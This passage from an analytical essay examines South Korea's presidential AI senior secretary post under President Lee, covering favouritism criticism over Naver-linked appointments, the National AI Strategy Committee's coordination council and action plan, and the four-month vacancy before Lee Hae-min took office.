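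Kumar and Cho recall that when Ha began promoting sovereign AI at Naver, before his appointment, critics dismissed it as "marketing jargon" that served the company's commercial interests. The industry liked his closeness to business. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* described him as the industry's "representative voice" and reported that he sometimes attended more than 40 events in a month.

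The criticism grew on 23 June, when Lee nominated Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, as minister for small businesses and startups. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jaemyung Administration Ushers in 'Naver Era' with Consecutive Appointments* reported predictions that certain companies might benefit. A presidential official replied that Korea had to discard "the notion that specific companies or sectors are being favored" and break down barriers between government and business. In that report, the official did not explain how Ha would handle decisions that affected Naver.

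In July Lee nominated another Naver veteran, Choi Hwi-young, as culture minister, and Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party responded with a Facebook post titled "Naver Again?". He tied the appointments to allegations about Naver's sponsorship of a football club when Lee was mayor of Seongnam, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo Criticizes Appointment of Hwiyoung Choi as Minister of Culture*. A party committee worried about political bias because Naver also distributes news. On the same day, Asia Business Daily's *Choi Hwiyoung, Han Seongsuk, and Ha Jungwoo* reported both an industry insider's hope for faster digital policy and fears that the government would favour one company.

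These critics raised a conflict of interest over loyalty and favouritism, but said little about Ha's personal finances. In August, Ha named stock options as one of his practical worries about taking the job, in Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo Shares Thoughts on Joining the Presidential Office*. The later dispute over his shares concerned the startup Upstage, which maintained that he had followed standard procedures (Jun, 2026, in *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*).

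### Where the writers part

The Chosun Ilbo and Lee Duck-hwan both disliked a state that gave orders while others took the risk. The Chosun Ilbo wanted a public data centre to go ahead quickly, whereas Lee, a chemist, wanted the state out of the business altogether. The third call for bids moved towards Lee's position by leaving private investors in charge, but otherwise moved towards the newspaper's, since the state still initiated the project and helped to finance it.

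The president and the startup founders made different assumptions about American suppliers, which neither controlled, and their dispute over a national model depends largely on whose assumption proves right. If American companies keep selling access cheaply to anyone, the founders are right that public money would do more good in applications. If those companies raise prices or cut off foreign customers, Korea could fall back on its own model, which may be worth having even if it is somewhat worse.

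The writers disagreed about basic science and Naver because they differed over how far to trust people from the AI industry to protect everyone else's interests. Oh was willing to trust the new minister's word, and the presidential office asked the public to trust Ha's. Their critics wanted firmer guarantees, such as compulsory open source or a formal place for basic scientists in the system.

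## What the post's record shows about the disputes

By December 2026 the post was eighteen months old and President Lee had filled it twice. Its record bears on three questions that people could only argue about in 2025: whether an aide without a department can get ministries to work together, whether AI would crowd out the office's other fields, and how much the post's effectiveness depends on who holds it.

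### The council of chief AI officers

The AI senior secretary deals with the ministries mainly through a council of their chief AI officers, which did not exist when Ha took the job. The council dates from a presidential decree of 4 September 2025 that turned Yoon's National AI Committee into the National AI Strategy Committee. According to *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화*, by the law firm Shin & Kim (2025), the new committee gained the power to set long-term strategy, coordinate AI policies and projects between ministries, and check whether the ministries carry them out. The decree raised membership from 45 to 50 and added the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business. It also provided for three vice chairs instead of one, including a full-time civilian.

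Under the same decree, deputy heads of local governments sit on the council alongside the vice ministers. The president names the chair from among the committee's members. He chose his AI senior secretary, but nothing in Shin & Kim's summary reserves the chair for that post. The secretary leads the vice ministers because the president picked him, and the president could pick another committee member without changing the secretariat.

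The council's first large task was the government's AI action plan. According to the National AI Strategy Committee, its subcommittees and task forces held about a hundred meetings in the three months after the committee's launch on 8 September. The council also discussed the plan before the first draft appeared in November. The final version, from February 2026, contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, and it assigns each recommendation a responsible ministry and a deadline. The science ministry has 121 recommendations, and the education ministry comes second with 32. Ministries had to complete 81 recommendations by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of the year.

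A list like this gives the aide specific questions for each vice minister, which Ha lacked in June 2025, but no power to compel an answer. On data policy, for example, the committee complained that several laws and four bodies govern public and private data, which confuses the people who have to apply the rules. It promised a plan by June 2026 to divide responsibility among chief officers for technology, AI and data. The ministries were then to draft changes to the law and send them to the National Assembly by the end of the year. Deciding who is in charge of data therefore requires legislation, which neither the aide nor the council can pass.

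The best evidence that coordination was working came in May 2026, when the committee reviewed the plan's first quarter. It found 288 of the 326 recommendations on schedule and 38 in need of more work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026). ("Baek Kyun" is a mistranslation of Bae Kyung-hoon's name.) Ministries that shared a task set up ways to work together. The figures are good, but the ministries assessed themselves before the committee's experts reviewed the results, and only about a quarter of the recommendations had fallen due.

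The same article reports that the government had distributed 13,000 GPUs, although the uses it lists total only 10,000. The action plan requires the science ministry to secure at least 50,000 by the end of 2028.

Outside opinion was also fairly favourable at that point. *중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야* (박, 2026) reports on a roundtable that judged the first year of AI policy effective. The participants included Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru and Choi Kyung-jin of the AI law society, who had both criticised the candidates' pledges a year earlier. But according to the headline, the AI control tower needed a new role.

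The council's meeting record is less encouraging. It held four meetings by January 2026 and then none until 2 October, according to ZDNet Korea's *이해민 AI수석, 부처 간 소통 시동* (2026). Ha's departure explains only part of that gap, because he remained in office for about three months after the January meeting. The post was then vacant for four months.

His successor, Lee Hae-min, chaired the October meeting. She said she had seen "partitions" (칸막이) between ministries slow down good policies, both when she worked in business and in the National Assembly, according to 박 (2026), in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*. She wanted the council to solve problems instead of just hearing reports, and promised to take up disputes herself. She also expanded it from 28 ministerial-level bodies to 42 agencies, including those for personnel, legislation and statistics. The five agenda items included a framework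 for AI laws, the launch of the free "AI for All" service and a government-wide data pipeline.

Her remarks almost exactly repeat the complaint behind the candidates' proposals in spring 2025. A new aide has reasons to describe the problem as large, but she was speaking to the officials concerned, and her diagnosis suggests that Ha had not solved it. She also relied on persuasion, asking the agencies to find joint projects themselves and to be frank about their difficulties.

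### Three bodies with the same task

In August 2026, 장 described a division of work that left coordination to the presidential office, but the formal powers overlap more than that. The September decree gives the job of coordinating ministries to the committee as well. Ha, who returned as the committee's full-time vice chair, promised at his first press conference to "actively coordinate issues among government ministries," according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. The science minister chairs a separate council for settling disputes, and his ministry is responsible for more than a third of the action plan.

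The AI senior secretary is the lowest-ranking of the three. Ha now holds ministerial rank and co-leads the council of chief AI officers with Lee Hae-min, although he missed the October meeting because he was abroad.

장 reported concerns in the industry that unclear boundaries could lead several bodies to review the same project and add stages to each decision. The risk would grow if the committee involved itself in the details of projects or the presidential office in carrying them out. The committee has since become more involved in projects. 안 (2026) reported in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* that Ha said at the committee's first anniversary on 8 September that he would organise its work around projects with clear results instead of subcommittees. Later that month the government gave the committee an official who had run major AI projects, according to ZDNet Korea's *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력'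 김경만* (2026). This official may well speed up the committee's work, but the science ministry is already responsible for carrying out projects.

Evidence of success would be a case in which a ministry gave up a programme, shared its data or accepted another ministry's lead after the AI senior secretary stepped in. Neither the May review nor the accounts of the October meeting describe such a case. The data laws are a convenient test because the action plan sets a date for them. If the ministries agree on a bill, someone has coordinated them, but readers would need the council's minutes to tell whether it was the secretary, the committee or the science minister.

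### Science, population and climate

정 complained that people had come to see the whole AI office as existing for AI, and wrote that the science ministry was also behaving like a "ministry of AI". He did not object to the choice of Lee Hae-min and praised her sharp questions in the Assembly about Yoon's research cuts, but he was worried by the statement she made when the president chose her. The passages he quotes from it focus on AI and include science, but do not mention population or climate.

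Two months earlier, the leaders of Korea's scientific organisations had been much more positive. In The Asia Business Daily's *Science and Technology Return to the Heart of National Policy*, Jung Jin-ho, president of the Korean Academy of Science and Technology, said the government's main achievement was returning science to the centre of national policy. The research budget for 2026 had reached about 35 trillion won, the largest ever, and spending on basic research had risen considerably. The government was also abolishing the project-based system, under which public research institutes had to win contracts to cover part of their researchers' pay. Jung also saw the science minister's promotion to deputy prime minister as a sign of change.

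The record budget largely answers the fears of 2025, because scientists now had money as well as the minister's promise. But the total does not show how much of the increase went to AI, so funding could still have shifted away from other fields. Kwon Oh-nam, president of the Korean Federation of Science and Technology Societies, welcomed the budget but said investment in AI should rest on strong basic research. Kwon also warned against letting research funding rise and fall with the political cycle.

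정 and Jung could both be right, because Jung looked at money and status across the whole government, while 정 looked at the attention of one presidential office. The article credits the government in general for the research budget and mentions the AI senior secretary only as part of AI policy. Whatever the aide did, science may have done well because it had a deputy prime minister and a president keen to reverse Yoon's cuts.

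Population and climate have no comparable defender. 정 names the two secretaries and explains why their fields are urgent, but neither he nor 장 mentions any measure that either secretary took. This is weak evidence of neglect, since secretaries work out of sight and ministries announce the results. But it leaves little evidence for the claim that the wide mandate has helped these fields.

Population and climate both appear in the action plan, in a supporting role. The plan lists the law on low birth rates and ageing among those the government may amend to build an AI-based welfare system. The climate ministry has to fit the electricity needs of data centres into its national power plan and draw up incentives for foreign companies to build them outside the Seoul area. An AI plan will naturally treat other policies this way. Still, it is the most detailed product of the system Ha helped to run,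 and the achievements these writers discuss include no similar document from his office on population or climate.

Energy gained another adviser in August 2026, when the president's staff announced a "mega-project adviser" and chose Lee Won-ju, who ran energy transition policy at the climate ministry. 장 thought this would free Lee Hae-min to concentrate on technology policy and coordination. It probably will, and the appointment also suggests that the president's staff found the original portfolio too large for one aide. 장 listed the senior secretary's responsibilities beyond AI as biotechnology, climate technology, energy and science, and did not mention population.

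A breakdown of research spending by field over several years would largely settle the argument about science. For the other two fields, it would help to know what the secretaries proposed, which ministries acted on it, and whether putting those fields under the same aide as AI ever changed a decision. A choice between supplying power to a data centre and meeting a climate target would be a good case to examine.

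### Four months without a senior secretary

Ha left at the end of April 2026, after ten and a half months, to run for the National Assembly in Busan. Im Moon-young, the committee's full-time vice chair, left in early May to run in Gwangju. Both ran for the president's Democratic Party in the by-elections of 3 June, and Im won while Ha lost. The president's staff did not name Ha's successor, Lee Hae-min, until 30 August. When she took office on 1 September, the post had been empty for more than a quarter of its existence.

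In May, a reporter's column in The Asia Business Daily, *AI Leaders Step Down in Less Than a Year... Sincerity in Question*, accused the two men of seeking personal recognition. They could have worked on AI policy for another four years, whereas a member for Busan or Gwangju would have only two years left in the term and would have to spend much of that time on local issues. The column listed unfinished work, including choosing a region for a data centre and building Korean foundation models, the large general models that other AI products can build on. An official at the science ministry complained of a severe staff shortage.

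Jeong Cheong-rae, the party's leader, replied in effect that AI policy also needs experts in the Assembly. Several items in the action plan require new laws, which supports his argument. But the president then recruited Lee Hae-min, one of the Assembly's leading AI specialists, for his office. Lee, a former Google employee and a member of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, had worked on the AI Basic Act and the law on AI data centres. An industry source told 장 that her departure might leave a gap in the Assembly just as follow-up legislation was due.

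On 17 June, 장 (2026), in *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, reported that the presidential office had in effect chosen Lee Ki-hyuk, who managed relations with Korean startups at Amazon Web Services, as Ha's successor. Some in the industry saw a possible conflict of interest and asked how an employee of an American cloud company would run a policy of sovereign AI. The objection to Ha had been the opposite, because his former employer stood to gain from that policy. 유 (2026), in *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가*, reported that by 2 July the office was reconsidering the choice from scratch, and Lee Ki-hyuk was never appointed.

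장's report also shows that the mandate only loosely constrains whoever holds the post. 장 wrote that the office had concentrated on Korean models and sovereign AI under Ha, and was expected to take on startups and cooperation with foreign companies under Lee Ki-hyuk. No one had proposed a new decree or mandate, so the expected change came entirely from the candidate's career.

Much of the programme continued without a senior secretary. In *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, 박 (2026) noted that 6 August was the hundredth day of the vacancy and warned that the drive to become a top-three AI power was losing momentum. But 박 also reported that the president was pursuing three "mega-projects" and that the science ministry had broken ground on the National AI Computing Center and started work on AI for All. Bae, the science minister, had taken over Im's duties at the committee on 14 May and led the review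 of the action plan that day.

These projects already had the backing of a ministry or the president, so they are a weak test of whether the aide's absence mattered. Work between ministries is a better test, and the vacancy had a clearer effect there. The council of chief AI officers did not meet once, although the president could have named Bae or another committee member to chair it. 장 reported that much of the burden of both coordination and execution had fallen on the science ministry, which was already short of staff.

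In *AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일* (이, 2026), Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argued that the harm was greater. He wrote that in those months the world's AI industry had moved from chatbots to agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves, while Korean strategy had not changed. He wanted the government to buy completed tasks instead of software licences, open public data to agents, and become the first large customer for Korean AI chips.

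His proposals are sensible, but he does not identify a decision that the vacancy delayed. The government completed its action plan in February, while Ha was in office, so any outdated assumptions in it predate the vacancy. The plan also did not overlook agents, since it calls for the science ministry and the privacy regulator to prepare for agents' security risks by the end of 2026.

The post was vacant in June, when the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The control was important to Ha's case for sovereign AI because it showed that Washington could interrupt the supply that the startup founders of 2025 had relied on, even if American companies wanted to sell. At the end of August, Ha cited it as a reason to keep the ability to build such models at home. He also conceded that the national model project needed a review, because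 people doubted both its evaluations and its chances of catching up.

Kang Hoon-sik justified Ha's return by citing his expertise and his knowledge of the committee, which Ha had helped to launch. Critics had already objected to the idea as a "revolving door" appointment. Rehiring Ha preserved some continuity, and he said in September that consistent policy was very important until at least 2030. But if the government has to bring back the same person to get continuity, the office does not yet provide much of it.

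The secretary for national AI policy, who works under the senior secretary, changed too. Kim Woo-chang left on 1 November, and Lee Ji-su, a former Samsung Electronics executive who had worked on the company's Bixby voice assistant, replaced him the next day. 문 noted that people from industry now held all the AI policy posts in the presidential office. Within about six months, the president had replaced both the senior secretary and the only subordinate secretary whose title included AI.

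Because Ha and Im left in the same fortnight, one vacancy is not enough to separate the effects of their departures. The next change of senior secretary will be more informative if the committee keeps its vice chair. If the council of chief AI officers keeps meeting, under Ha or a deputy, the ministries have a working routine that can outlast its founders. If the council lapses for another nine months, coordination still depends on having the right person in the job.
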